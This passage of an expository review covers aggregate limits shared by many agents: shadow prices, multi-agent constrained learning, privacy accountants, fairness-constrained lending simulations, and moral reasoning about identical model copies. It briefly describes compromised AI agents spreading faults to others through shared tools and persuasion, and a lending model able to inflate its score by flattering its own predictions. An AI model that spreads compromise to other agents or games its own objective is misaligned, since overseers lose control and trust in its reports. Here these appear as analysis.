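Fading loses the actual total. Suppose group A receives, on average, 0.1 more loans per step than group B. With γ = 0.99, the remembered gap levels off at 10, while the real gap reaches 1,000 after 10,000 steps. If the lender then treats both groups equally, the remembered gap disappears within a few hundred steps, but the real gap stays at 1,000.

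Sometimes people want a memory that fades. Kumar and Yeoh give the example of Alice, who is the only participant for ten steps before Bob joins. With a full tally, Bob might get everything until he catches up, so Alice is penalized for having been there first. A fading memory reduces this penalty. It suits a water budget much less well, because forgetting past withdrawals does not refill the reservoir.

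### One price for many agents

When many agents share a limit, each needs to know something about the others' use of it. In a weakly coupled decision process, several decision problems are independent except for a limit on their combined actions. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) gives the example of stocking several kinds of goods from one budget.

A shadow price splits such a problem into separate ones. *Dynamic Driver Allocation Under Latent Demand Regimes* (2026) does this for drivers shared among stores by subtracting a fixed price per driver from each store's reward. Each store then chooses its number of drivers independently. For ten stores with 20 possible states each, this turns one problem with about 10 trillion joint states into ten problems with 20 states each.

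Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent share 100 uses of some service, and the value of a use to each copy is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1. At a price of $0.90 per use, about 100 copies will find the service worth using. Their uses are worth about $95 in total, compared with $50 for 100 copies picked at random. Each copy needs to know only the price and what a use is worth to it. A coordinator who doesn't know the values can find the price with a primal-dual algorithm. *Lagrangian Relaxation for Multi-Action Partially Observable Restless Bandits* (2025) adjusts the price more slowly than it updates the agents' estimates, so the price hardly changes while the agents learn.

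A single price for a whole month replaces the daily limit on drivers with a looser limit on the average. The average can stay at ten a day while the stores request 15 drivers on Monday and five on Tuesday, so the operator still needs a rule for deciding which of Monday's requests to fill. As *Weakly Coupled Deep Q-Networks* (2023) notes, the solution to the looser problem is always worth at least as much as the best real allocation, so it gives an upper bound on that allocation's value.

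Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), in *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus*, remove the coordinator. In their simulation, buildings with solar panels and batteries share a limit on average grid use, which they set at 27% of peak demand. The agents work as follows:

1. Each building's agent trains alone and learns how to act at every price in a range.
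2. During operation, each agent keeps its own copy of the price. It raises the price when the building uses more than an equal share of the limit and lowers it otherwise.
3. Each agent then moves its price towards the average of its neighbours' prices, and repeats from step 2.

With these exchanges, the prices converged, the buildings stayed within the limit and met their demand, and the cost was within 0.2% of a centralised solution. Without them, the same trained agents kept to the limit only by postponing demand indefinitely. An equal share of the electricity was too little for two buildings that needed twice as much as the others, so their prices climbed to the maximum. Fixed prices also did badly. Of 414 combinations of prices for the grid limit and for unmet demand, only seven worked. The method scaled to 1,000 agents.

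### When a common price leaves a gap

The buildings are an easy case in one respect, because no building's action changes another's situation and the costs and grid use add up. Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show that prices can fail when agents' actions interact. The single-agent proof by Paternain and colleagues relied on any blend of two achievable behaviours also being achievable, but agents that randomise independently can't produce every blend of their joint behaviours.

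Suppose two agents share a radio channel that works only when exactly one of them transmits, and each must transmit in at least half of all time slots. If they take turns, every slot succeeds. If each decides independently, the best they can do is transmit with probability one half. Only half the slots then succeed, because both agents transmit in a quarter of them and neither does in another quarter. The best upper bound from Lagrange multipliers is still 100% success, so the duality gap is 50 percentage points. The agents could close this gap by using a shared coin flip to decide who transmits in each slot.

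Chen and colleagues construct an example with a gap of 3/4 in which the primal-dual algorithm produces a policy that breaks the constraints in every round. A method without prices, which improves whichever constraint is currently violated, gets close to the best policy from suitable starting points. In another of their examples, the primal-dual algorithm succeeds and the method without prices fails, so neither is a safe default. No known algorithm solves the general problem efficiently.

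*Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023) proves that the duality gap is zero in a different formulation, but the proof requires a convex set of policies, which contains every mixture of its members. Whether a shared Lagrange multiplier is enough therefore depends on whether the agents can coordinate their randomness, which separate instances of a language model usually can't do.

### A thousand copies that cannot communicate

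A penalty on each unit of use can control expected use without any coordination between copies. But copies that can't see the running total can't stop when it reaches the limit, so they need a safety margin.

Suppose 1,000 copies share a limit of 100 uses, and each acts independently with probability 0.10. They average 100 uses, with a standard deviation of about 9.5, and exceed the limit about 47% of the time. Lowering the probability to 0.08 reduces the average to 80 and the chance of a breach to about 1%, but leaves a fifth of the capacity unused on average. For copies that value the service at up to $1, this change requires raising the price from $0.90 to $0.92.

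The margin shrinks, relative to the limit, as the number of copies grows.

| Copies | Limit | Probability that gives about a 1% chance of a breach | Average share of the limit unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.049 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.080 | 20% |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.0978 | 2% |

Having many agents helps because their independent choices average out. *Mean-Field Approximation of Cooperative Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (CMARL)* (Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri, 2024) uses this effect to replace a constrained problem with very many agents with a simpler one about the population as a whole.

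Serial numbers would work even better. If each copy had one and only those with numbers ending in zero acted, exactly 100 copies would act, without messages or a safety margin. But the rule would ignore which copies needed the service most, and someone would have to assign the numbers.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

These margins all assume that the copies' choices are independent, which is doubtful for copies of one model. Suppose each of 1,000 copies acts with probability 0.06, and a fault with probability 0.02 makes it act regardless. If faults affect the copies independently, about 79 copies act on average, and the total exceeds the limit of 100 about 0.7% of the time. If a single fault affects every copy, the average is still about 79, but 2% of the time all 1,000 copies act, which is ten times the limit and would happen just as often if the 0.06 were lowered to zero.

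Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove a general version. In their model, the harm from each agent is the sum of an error of its own and a shock that hits every agent. The shock has size M and probability p, and the agents' own errors average μ. They measure risk by expected shortfall, the average harm over the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. As the number of agents grows, the average harm per agent in the worst 5% of cases approaches

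Mp / 0.05 + μ,

as long as p is at most 0.05. The number of agents doesn't appear in this formula. In the example, M is 0.94, p is 0.02 and μ is 0.06, which gives 0.436, or 436 uses per thousand copies. Without a common shock, the figure would approach the ordinary average.

Nagaraj and Lee show that running different models may not be a sufficient remedy if agents respond to one another. Suppose agents run on unrelated models with no shared fault. Their inclinations to act average 0.06, and each agent adds a fraction λ of the group's average behaviour. The group then settles at 0.06/(1 − λ). If λ rises from 0.2 in calm conditions to 0.5 under stress, 1,000 agents go from 75 uses to 120.

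Nagaraj and Lee call it a conjecture that agents defer to one another more under stress. They cite a 2025 experiment by Hansen and Lee in which language-model agents followed their own information in 61% to 97% of decisions, compared with 46% to 51% for humans, so the usual level of deference may be low. When the researchers in the same experiment swapped the colours of the signals, so that red meant good news, about a quarter of the agents' decisions became outright errors, even though the prompt restated the probabilities in full. Copies with the same training would probably make similar errors.

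Agents that exchange messages can also pass on mistakes. If each compromised agent compromises an average of 0.8 others through shared tools and 0.4 through persuasion, neither route could sustain an outbreak alone. But the combined average is 1.2, so the problem can spread through much of the group, assuming persuaded agents spread it by both routes.

This work mainly lacks measurements. Its parameters are illustrative, and nobody has estimated how often a fault affects all copies of a deployed model at once. Still, the theorem shows that a safety margin calculated from independent errors gives little information about shared ones.

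### Privacy budgets

A counter that every request must pass through avoids the problem of shared mistakes, because it blocks any request over the limit, whatever caused it. Differential privacy, probably the best-solved case of an aggregate constraint, relies on such a counter. It lets analysts ask statistical questions about a database without learning much about any one person in it.

Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced the definition in 2006. Take any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible answers,

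P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

With ε = 0.1, adding or removing someone's record can make any answer at most about 10.5% more likely. To stay within this limit when answering "How many patients have diabetes?", the system adds random noise that typically shifts the count by about 10. One such answer reveals almost nothing about any patient. But if an analyst asks the same question 10,000 times and the system draws new noise each time, the analyst can average out the noise and learn the exact count. By comparing it with an exact count that leaves out one patient, the analyst can learn whether that patient has diabetes.

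Composition theorems bound how quickly the losses add up. In the simplest one, answers with losses ε₁, ε₂ and so on have a combined loss of at most their sum. The probability of a series of answers is the product of each answer's probability given the earlier ones. One record can change each of these probabilities by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is that answer's loss, and multiplying these bounds adds the exponents. The result holds even if the analyst chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers.

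A stronger theorem, which Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan published in 2010, gives a much smaller total for long series. For k answers with loss ε each, the combined loss is at most

ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1),

if the definition tolerates a small extra probability δ. For 10,000 answers with ε = 0.01 each, the simple sum is 100, which is no protection at all. With δ at one in a million, the stronger bound is about 6.3. The actual losses vary at random and partly cancel, much as the choices of independent copies do.

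An accountant, in this field, is a simple kind of shield: a program that keeps a running total of the loss and blocks further answers once the total reaches the budget. With a budget of 1 and a loss of 0.1 per question, it allows ten answers and blocks the eleventh. The same limit applies whether one analyst asks all the questions or a thousand copies of an agent ask one each.

This works because the designer knows the largest possible loss from each answer before releasing it. That limit follows from how the system generates the noise, so nobody has to estimate it from outcomes. The system also draws new noise for every answer, which creates the independence that the copies could not guarantee. If a faulty generator repeated the same noise, an analyst could request a total with and without one person and subtract to get that person's value exactly.

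Refusing to answer is also safe if the accountant's decision depends only on the announced losses, because the refusal then uses none of the budget. A lender has no such option, because each loan it refuses changes the approval ratio. Even for privacy, the guarantee covers only the answers that one accountant tracks. If two hospitals hold records on the same patient and each uses a budget of 1, the patient's total privacy loss can reach 2 without either hospital's accountant recording a breach.

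## Simulations of lending and hiring agents trained for group fairness

A lender's decisions affect its future applicants as well as its approval ratio. Someone who repays a loan gets a better credit score, someone who defaults gets a worse one, and someone the lender turns away never gets to show that they would have repaid. A group-fairness rule can therefore look good over one round of decisions and bad over twenty. Researchers mostly study this in simulation because they can't rerun years of real lending under a different rule.

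### How a fairness rule can hurt the group it protects

Lydia Liu and colleagues raised the problem in 2018 with a model of one round of lending and its effect on credit scores. According to Jabbari and Wang, who build on that model, Liu and colleagues found that a lender that keeps enforcing a one-round fairness rule can stall a disadvantaged group's progress or widen the gap between groups, and sometimes leaves that group worse off than a lender that seeks only profit. The rules were equal approval rates and equality of opportunity, which requires that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in every group.

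For example, suppose a lender earns $100 on a repaid loan and loses $400 on a default, so it breaks even on a borrower with an 80% chance of repaying. Repaying raises a borrower's credit score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100, so the expected score rises only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. Of the 500 applicants in Group A, 400 have a 90% chance of repaying and 100 have a 50% chance. Of the 100 applicants in Group B, 20 have a 90% chance, 20 have a 75% chance and 60 have a 50% chance. The lender knows each applicant's chance of repaying and approves the safest applicants first.

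| Lender's rule | Approvals in group B | Average change in group B's scores | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 20 | +7.0 | $21,000 |
| Approve everyone whose score should rise | 40 | +9.5 | $20,500 |
| Four-fifths rule | 64 | +3.5 | $16,900 |
| Equal approval rates | 80 | −0.5 | $14,500 |

The lender approves 80% of group A in every row. Group A is so much larger that approving more of group B is the cheapest way to satisfy either fairness rule. The first 20 extra approvals in group B help the borrowers, who usually repay. After that, only applicants with a 50% chance of repaying are left, and each loan lowers the borrower's score by 25 points on average. Under equal approval rates, these score losses outweigh all the gains.

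In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues simulated lending and similar systems over many rounds. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) cites their work and that of Liu and colleagues for the conclusion that fairness in every round does not guarantee fairness in the long run, because the population reacts to the decisions.

The reaction can also favour fairness. Lending to group B's 20 middle applicants costs the lender $500 in the first round. But 15 of them should repay, and if one repayment raises a borrower's chance of repaying the next loan to 90%, those 15 will bring in $750 in the next round.

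### The price of fairness in one round and in many

Jabbari and Wang measure this trade-off as the price of fairness, the largest share of the best possible profit that a lender gives up in any population by obeying a fairness rule. Their rule caps the difference between the two groups' average scores after lending. The lender sees each applicant's score and group.

They prove that the one-round price approaches 100% as the cap approaches zero, even if the groups are almost identical. For example, suppose two groups of 1,000 people have the same average score, and the only ten people worth lending to are in group A. Loans to those ten would raise group A's average, but nobody in group B could expect to gain from a loan. A rule that keeps the averages equal would therefore forbid every profitable loan, unless the lender also made loans it expected to fail.

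Over many rounds, the loss from requiring fairness can almost disappear. Jabbari and Wang analyse an "investment" policy that lends to people whose scores should rise, including some who are unprofitable at first. Scores have a maximum, so with enough rounds nearly everyone in both groups who receives loans under the policy reaches it and then repays reliably. The proof for ordinary lending needs strong assumptions, such as that everyone worth investing in is already very unlikely to default and that people with the maximum score never default. The guarantee also covers only caps loose enough to allow for the people nobody should lend to.

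Their simulation relaxes some of these assumptions and follows a million people for 100 rounds, with repayment probability rising in a straight line from 0 at the lowest score to 1 at the highest. In this population, the investment policy narrowed the gap between the groups and earned more in total than three alternatives: one that maximised immediate profit, one that allowed a small gap and one that forced the expected gap to zero in every round. A lender using the investment policy would need enough money to survive the early losses. None of the four policies had to learn, since each used the true repayment probabilities.

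### Separating the effects of loans from everything else

Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, measure long-run fairness by adding up how much each person's credit score improves over the whole simulation and comparing the groups' averages. Their agent is a neural network that sees an applicant's group and credit score but not whether the applicant can repay. They train it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps each policy update small. They subtract a multiple of the squared gap between the groups' averages from the training objective, and this multiple stays fixed, unlike a shadow price.

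They then split the gap into three parts by comparing the agent with an imaginary lender that refuses everyone:

- The environmental part is the gap that would arise without any loans, for example because one group's scores tend to drift down.
- The direct part comes from the immediate effect of loans on the scores of people who get them.
- The delayed part arises because past loans have moved people to different scores, where the same later drift can matter more or less.

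In a version of D'Amour and colleagues' loan simulator, training changed the direct part much more than the delayed part. Lear and Zhang's agent had a smaller gap in score improvement than ordinary PPO and two fairness methods with other targets, as expected, since only their agent was trained to reduce that gap. They call profit "fairly competitive" but plot it without giving numbers.

They also tested a short-term rule, benefit fairness, which requires that two people who would gain equally from a loan have the same chance of getting one. The profit-only lender in the table satisfies this rule because it approves every 90% applicant in both groups and nobody else. But scores rise by an average of 28 points in group A and 7 in group B, because a larger share of group A are 90% applicants. The rule closes the direct gap only if both groups have the same mix of applicants. Adding it to the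 training objective tended to reduce profit.

### Learning only from the people who were approved

Equality of opportunity compares groups' approval rates among applicants who would repay, but a lender learns who repays only among the people it approves. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. If the gap between groups is calculated from approved applicants alone, every group's approval rate is 100% and the gap is always zero. An agent trained on that number gets no penalty, no matter how many creditworthy applicants it rejects.

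Valdrighi and colleagues train a second model to predict whether refused applicants would have repaid, and use its predictions to fill in the missing outcomes. Errors in those predictions distort the measured gap even if they are the same size in both groups. Suppose the lender refuses 40% of group A and 80% of group B, and the model underestimates the repayment rate of refused people by 10 percentage points in each. Group A's overall repayment rate is then estimated 4 points too low and group B's 8 points too low, so the difference between them is wrong by 4 points.

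Their algorithm, SELLF, therefore does three things:

1. It penalises the agent whenever the measured gap is more than half the permitted gap, which leaves the other half for prediction errors.
2. It gives more weight, when training the prediction model, to approved people who resemble those the lender usually refuses.
3. It penalises policies that separate approved and refused people too sharply, because the model then has few relevant cases to learn from.

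In the lending simulation, each applicant has a score from 1 to 10, which rises by one after a repayment and falls by one after a default. The agent sees each applicant's score and group. The permitted gap was 0.05. Valdrighi and colleagues trained every agent for 500,000 steps and then ran it for 10,000. The profits below exclude the 1,000 units of money each agent started with.

| Agent | Gap in approval rates among people who would repay | Profit |
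|---|---|---|
| PPO, profit only | 0.38 | 625 |
| Three fairness or constraint methods that used approved applicants only | 0.30 to 0.41 | 627 to 630 |
| One of those methods, given everyone's true outcome | 0.05 | 157 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 246 |
| SELLF, but always refusing the least promising applicants | 0.05 | 326 |

The three methods that relied on approved applicants behaved like the profit-only agent, as expected from the argument above. SELLF nearly closed the gap but lost 61% of the profit. The loss looks like only 23% if the starting money is included. Fairness doesn't require losing that much, because the last agent in the table stayed within the limit and lost 48%. The agent that knew everyone's outcome could in principle have followed the same policy, so its even lower profit is due to how it was trained.

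The results were weaker in other simulations. In a simulation of admission to an exam preparation course, the limit applied to the difference between the groups' pass rates. SELLF reduced this difference only from 0.15 to 0.12, and no agent reached 0.05, because the students' starting positions mattered much more than the agent's choices. In a simulation of bail decisions, one constrained agent finished with exactly the money it started with, which suggests that it released nobody.

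SELLF's guarantee assumes that anyone the lender might refuse also had some chance of approval under an earlier policy. In practice, the lender has to approve some doubtful applicants at random. Lee, Padh and colleagues (*Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, 2026) warn that two people with the same record could then get different decisions, which may break discrimination law in some places.

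Their own simulation had no fairness constraint. A lender made decisions for ten quarters, and several versions made some exploratory loans to applicants near the approval threshold. Another version also counted the estimated value of loans it had refused. When the simulated data understated the minority's ability to repay, that version had smaller gaps between groups at little or no cost in profit. When the data were unbiased, it earned slightly less.

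However, the printed formula for training that version credits the lender with the expected profit on refused loans, calculated from the model's own predictions. The model can therefore raise its score by making more favorable predictions about the people it refuses, which may account for some of the improvement.

### Hiring, fraud checks and several tasks at once

An agent that meets one fairness target can miss others. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues, 2025) treats each fairness measure as an extra reward instead of setting a limit in advance. Each measure is calculated over a sliding window of recent decisions, which is a simple form of the memory that history-dependent fairness requires. One network learns many policies that balance performance and fairness differently, and people choose among them afterwards.

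The experiments cover two problems, with ten runs of 500,000 steps each. In the first, an agent builds a team of 100 from simulated applicants based on Belgian population statistics. It sees each applicant's features and the current team. In the second, an agent decides which credit card transactions need an extra identity check, and should treat customers from two continents alike. About 10% of the transactions are fraudulent. The baseline for both problems is an agent trained only for performance. The best baseline agents scored 46.5 in hiring and 906 in fraud detection.

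In hiring, Cimpean and colleagues report high fairness between men and women for a minor loss of performance. But the agents trained only for performance already had almost no gap between men and women, so the fairness objective had little to correct. The agent also learns from the simulator whether each decision was right, even for people it rejects, so the selective labels problem doesn't arise. Individual fairness, which requires similar treatment for similar applicants, was harder to achieve than fairness between men and women.

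Fraud detection was a harder test. Policies with nearly the same performance differed widely in how evenly they caught fraud on the two continents, and in how often a flagged transaction was fraudulent on each. Prioritizing performance worsened the second measure in every combination of goals tested.

A policy that is fair on one task may be unfair on another. For example, a lender might approve both groups at the same rate but raise credit limits faster for one of them. In *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) require the difference in expected reward between groups to stay under a limit on every task. For small problems, they prove that with high probability their algorithm never breaks the limit during training, if it starts from a policy known to be fair. For larger problems, they use constrained policy optimization with a separate policy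 for each group, but this method does not have the same guarantee.

In their experiments, the groups are simulated robots with different bodies, such as a standard two-legged runner and one with feet twice as large, and the tasks are running forwards and running backwards. Each agent sees its robot's physical state. The baseline method could constrain only one task at a time, and Song and colleagues strengthened it by alternating it between the two. Across six pairs of robots, constraining both tasks together reduced the larger of the two gaps by 17% to 58%. For the standard and big-footed runners, it fell from 392 to 166. Song and colleagues report no significant loss of average reward, which they show in plots.

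This is evidence that the optimisation works, but we can infer little from it about lending, because using a separate policy for each group, which is harmless with robots, may be illegal with loan applicants.

### Which definition to train for

All these methods need a fairness target, and the common targets conflict. In the example with 500 and 100 applicants, suppose the lender keeps its 400 approvals in group A. Equal approval rates require 80 approvals in group B. Equality of opportunity requires about 85, because many of group B's future repayers are among the applicants with a 50% chance of repaying. Equal repayment rates among approved borrowers allow only 20, since approving anyone else would bring group B's rate below 90%.

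More data would not remove the conflict. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved in 2017 that three natural fairness conditions on risk scores can't all hold unless the groups have equal rates of the outcome or the predictions are perfect.

Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues go further in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2023). They argue that formal fairness constraints typically produce policies that are worse than some alternative by every goal the decision-maker cares about, and so can harm the groups they are meant to protect. In the lending table, for example, approving 40 people in group B is better for both the lender's profit and group B's scores than following the four-fifths rule. Corbett-Davies and colleagues recommend estimating the consequences of each policy and choosing the best one directly.

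Whether 40 approvals is better depends on what counts as a benefit. Under the four-fifths rule, 24 more people in group B get a loan, and about 12 of them should repay it. If getting a loan matters in itself, for example because it pays for a car that someone needs for work, the four-fifths rule has an advantage too.

Defenders of explicit constraints accept that someone has to make this choice and want it made openly. Cimpean and colleagues would show the people responsible the trade-offs before they pick a policy. Lee, Padh and colleagues say the decision-maker must define which inequalities are acceptable. In their example, discrimination in the job market makes women riskier borrowers. A lender that equalises repayment rates among approved borrowers passes this disadvantage on to women, while one that equalises approval rates absorbs some of the cost.

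Imposing a constraint and forecasting consequences both involve a judgement about what matters. In practice, they differ in how they can be checked. An auditor can calculate an approval ratio from the lender's records, but needs a model of how borrowers respond to loans to tell whether a policy improved group B's prospects. If that model is wrong, a lender that chooses policies by their consequences may choose the wrong one.

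### How much the simulator decides

The simulations often start from real data. Valdrighi and colleagues based their applicants on credit scores, court records and Brazilian school exams, and Lear and Zhang estimated repayment probabilities from two sets of real loans. But researchers mostly rely on assumptions about how people respond to decisions. In the lending models, a refusal has no effect on the applicant's score, though the score may drift anyway. A real applicant might turn to a more expensive lender or stop applying.

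Some of the simulations' assumptions make fairness easier to achieve. In Valdrighi and colleagues' simulator, a repayment and a default move the score by the same amount, so lending raises the expected score of anyone with a better than even chance of repaying. The lender, however, needs an 80% chance of repayment to make a profit. A fairness rule that requires more loans can therefore help the many people whose chances fall between 50% and 80%. In Jabbari and Wang's model, scores have a maximum, which helps the groups converge because people who reach it can't pull further ahead.

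The measure of success can matter as much. Lear and Zhang measure improvement by the change in the cube of the score, reasoning that progress is harder at higher levels. A rise from 5 to 6 therefore counts 13 times as much as a rise from 1 to 2, which gives little weight to early gains by people who start with low scores.

The result of the lending example reverses if a default lowers a borrower's score by 50 points instead of 100, even though the applicants, the lender's profits and the fairness rule stay the same. Loans to applicants with a 50% chance of repaying then leave their scores unchanged on average, and equal approval rates raise group B's average score by 13 points, compared with 8 under the profit-only policy.

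## Three ways an agent could reason about a total it cannot see

An agent trained with a shadow price or given a running tally doesn't have to work out for itself how its action affects the total. A language-model instance that handles one request often has neither. If it suspects that many other agents are taking the same kind of action and that together they do harm, it still has no obvious reason to hold back, because one more action would make no noticeable difference.

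### The no-difference problem

Derek Parfit gave the best-known cases of this problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one, each of a thousand torturers has one victim and turns a switch on that victim's machine a thousand times a day. No single turn makes a perceptible difference, but by evening the victim is in severe pain. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch on every machine once. The victims suffer as much as before, yet no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse.

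Benefits can work the same way. In another of Parfit's cases, many people can each pour a pint of water into a cart that will supply an equally large number of thirsty, wounded men. If there are a thousand people in each group, one pint gives each man about half a millilitre. If that is too little to be a reason for pouring, nobody has a reason to pour, and the men get nothing.

Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. This seems right about the torturers, but an agent that faces an aggregate constraint also needs to know how much it may do. Withdrawals from a reservoir, for example, do no harm until there are too many of them, and Parfit's principle doesn't determine how much each user may take.

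### Expected contribution

*Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) argues that such acts can make a difference. If a butcher orders chickens by the crate, most sales don't lead to a new order, but one sale in each crate does. A customer who can't tell which sale that is should take into account the small chance that their purchase will have a large effect. Similarly, if harm H occurs at every thousandth action and an agent doesn't know the current count, its action carries an expected harm of H/1000. If H is $5,000, the expected harm is $5, and the agent should act only if the action is worth more than that. The $5 works like a shadow price, except that the agent calculates it instead of receiving it.

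Let h(k) be the total harm after k actions, with h(0) = 0. The kth action adds h(k) − h(k−1). When these additions are summed over all N actions, the intermediate terms cancel and leave h(N), so the average addition is h(N)/N whether the harm builds up smoothly or arrives all at once. For an agent equally likely to be in any of the N positions, this average is the expected harm from its action.

Mark Budolfson and Julia Nefsky object that agents are often not in that position, because real thresholds have buffers. A shop that orders too much and throws away the surplus doesn't change its order because of a single sale. If a customer has good reason to think that sales are far from the level that would change the order, the expected effect of a purchase is well below the average effect.

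The 1,000 copies that shared 100 uses of a service show how large the discrepancy can be. If every total over 100 does the same amount of harm, one more use matters only if the other 999 copies make exactly 100 uses.

| Chance that each other copy acts | Their average total | Chance that one more use causes the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | About 1 in 23 billion |
| 8% | 80 | 0.3% |
| 10% | 100 | 4.2% |
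| 15% | 150 | Less than 1 in a million |

If 101 users shared the harm equally, each would account for about 1% of it. One more use is about four times as harmful as that when the total is close to the limit, and much less harmful when it is far from the limit. An operator who leaves a safety margin therefore gives each copy a reason to think that its own use is harmless. The last row is more worrying because once the copies have gone far over the limit, one more use adds almost no expected harm, so every copy that reasons this way carries on.

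Defenders of expected contribution reply that a buffer moves a threshold without removing it. If sales affect orders at all, some level of sales must change them, and a shop that waits longer to react will probably make a bigger change. A smaller chance of a larger effect can have the same expected value. Steven McMullen and Matthew Halteman added in 2019 that meat producers face strong competition and that supply chains pass on information about demand, which limits how much slack can persist. These replies work well for a market with many thresholds, where a buyer can't tell how close the next one is. They don't help with a single annual limit that everyone knows is far away or was passed long ago.

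Nefsky also objects that in Parfit's cases there may be no trigger at all. Kagan argued that if a victim reports feeling fine at the start and terrible at the end, some turn of the switch must have changed the report. Nefsky answered that words like "terrible" are vague, so there may be no exact turn at which the pain becomes terrible, just as no single grain turns a few grains of sand into a heap. Written limits partly avoid this problem because 0.8 and 100 are exact numbers, but the harm itself has no exact threshold there. Applicants from group B are hardly better off at a ratio of 0.800 than at 0.797.

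### Universalization

Universalization means judging an action by asking what would happen if everyone in the same position did the same. It is related to Kant's test for moral rules. When similar users share a quantity, it gives the right limit with very little information. If 500 households share a reservoir with a limit of a million litres a month, each can take 2,000. Taking 2,500 fails the test because 500 households doing so would use 1.25 million. A household can work this out without knowing the water level or what its neighbours use.

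The test can mislead when others do not comply. Suppose 200 of the households take 4,000 litres each and the other 300 keep to 2,000. The total is 1.4 million litres, so the reservoir runs down even though most households passed the test. To stay within the limit, the 300 would have to take only 667 litres each. Liam Murphy argued in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that people have to do their fair share but don't have to make up for those who shirk. That is a reasonable view of what a household owes, but the reservoir would still run down if the 300 acted on it.

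The test also works poorly when users have different roles. A hospital on the same reservoir might need 50,000 litres a month. If all 500 users took that much, they would use 25 million litres, so the hospital fails the test. Asking what would happen if every hospital did the same lets the hospital pass, because there is only one, but it also lets a household pass by describing itself as the only one with a large rose garden. The test cannot distinguish a good description from a convenient one, so someone has to decide beforehand which differences count.

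The test "what if everyone did that?" wrongly forbids some acts that are harmless only because few people do them. Suppose a bank with 1,000 customers keeps enough cash for 100 withdrawals a day, and about 30 customers come on a normal Tuesday. If all 1,000 came, the bank would run out, so the test forbids withdrawing cash on Tuesday or any other day. Marcus Singer, in *Generalization in Ethics* (1961), excluded cases like this, where it would also be bad if nobody did the thing. His exclusion lifts the ban but leaves customers without a rule for when to withdraw. A better rule, such as "withdraw cash when you need it", leads to about 30 withdrawals. If copies of an agent all have the same need, a rule that tells each copy to act at random with a set probability can limit the total instead.

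In *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965), David Lyons raised a difficulty for all such repairs. As a rule includes more of the circumstances, especially what others are doing, universalizing it comes closer to judging each act by its own effects. "Withdraw when fewer than 100 others will" never empties the bank, but a customer would already have to know the total to follow it. The test requires little information because it ignores what others actually do, and each correction for their behaviour requires the agent to know more.

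The lending example needs a different kind of information. An instance might try to work out what would happen if every instance refused borderline applicants with short credit histories. The ratio would be 0.70, but the instance can only calculate this if it knows that short histories are much more common in group B, which a single application doesn't show.

### One policy for every copy

For people, universalization (asking what would happen if everyone did the same) is hypothetical, because a household that leaves its sprinkler on doesn't turn on the neighbours' sprinklers. But copies of a model given the same input compute the same probabilities for every possible response. If the model's policy in some situation is always to act, every copy in that situation will act, so universalizing over the copies predicts what will happen.

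An agent that chooses a policy for all its copies should therefore count only those copies and treat everyone else's behaviour as fixed. Suppose copies of one model manage water for the 300 compliant households, while the other 200 will take 800,000 litres whatever happens. That leaves 200,000 litres of the million-litre limit, so the right policy is about 667 litres per compliant household. The table compares this with the other two ways of reasoning, assuming that each household would like 4,000 litres and that harm depends only on whether the total exceeds the limit.

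| Way of reasoning | What the agent has to know | Amount per household | Total for all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected contribution | How close the total is likely to be to the limit | 4,000 litres, since others have probably broken the limit already | 2 million litres |
| Universalization | The limit and the number of households | 2,000 litres | 1.4 million litres |
| One policy for all copies | The limit, the number of copies, and what everyone else will take | 667 litres | 1 million litres |

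Only the last of these keeps the total within the limit, but it needs the most information. An instance usually has no count of the other copies facing the same choice, so the developer or operator would have to provide one.

Decision theorists disagree about whether a copy should reason like this when it acts. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by its effects, which implies that a copy should take the others' choices as given, because its own output doesn't cause theirs. Rival theories let the copy treat its choice as settling what the others do, because all the copies run the same computation. David Lewis argued in 1979 that a prisoner's dilemma between two such similar players raises the same question. Developers can avoid the dispute because training changes every copy at once, so a developer who picks a policy causes the total in the ordinary sense.

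The copies' inputs also have to be alike in relevant ways. Copies with different instructions or different information about the limit may respond differently, so a policy has to cover each case separately.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic builds some of this reasoning into the document that guides the training of its Claude models. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that because many people with different intentions send Claude messages, its decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices". They published the document in January, and in late November Anthropic's page for it still presented it as the final authority on the company's vision for Claude.

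Claude can imagine that 1,000 users send the same message, for example a question about which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when mixed. A few senders may mean harm, but most are curious or want to stay safe, and the information is easy to find, so Claude should explain which chemicals to keep apart. It should be more hesitant to give step-by-step instructions for making such gases. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million could misuse them, while others are fine even if most senders mean harm.

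Let q be the share of senders who would do harm, h the harm each would do with an answer, and b the benefit to each of the others. Answering does more good than harm if (1 − q)b > qh. If one sender in 1,000 would do harm, refusing is better only when h is more than 999 times b.

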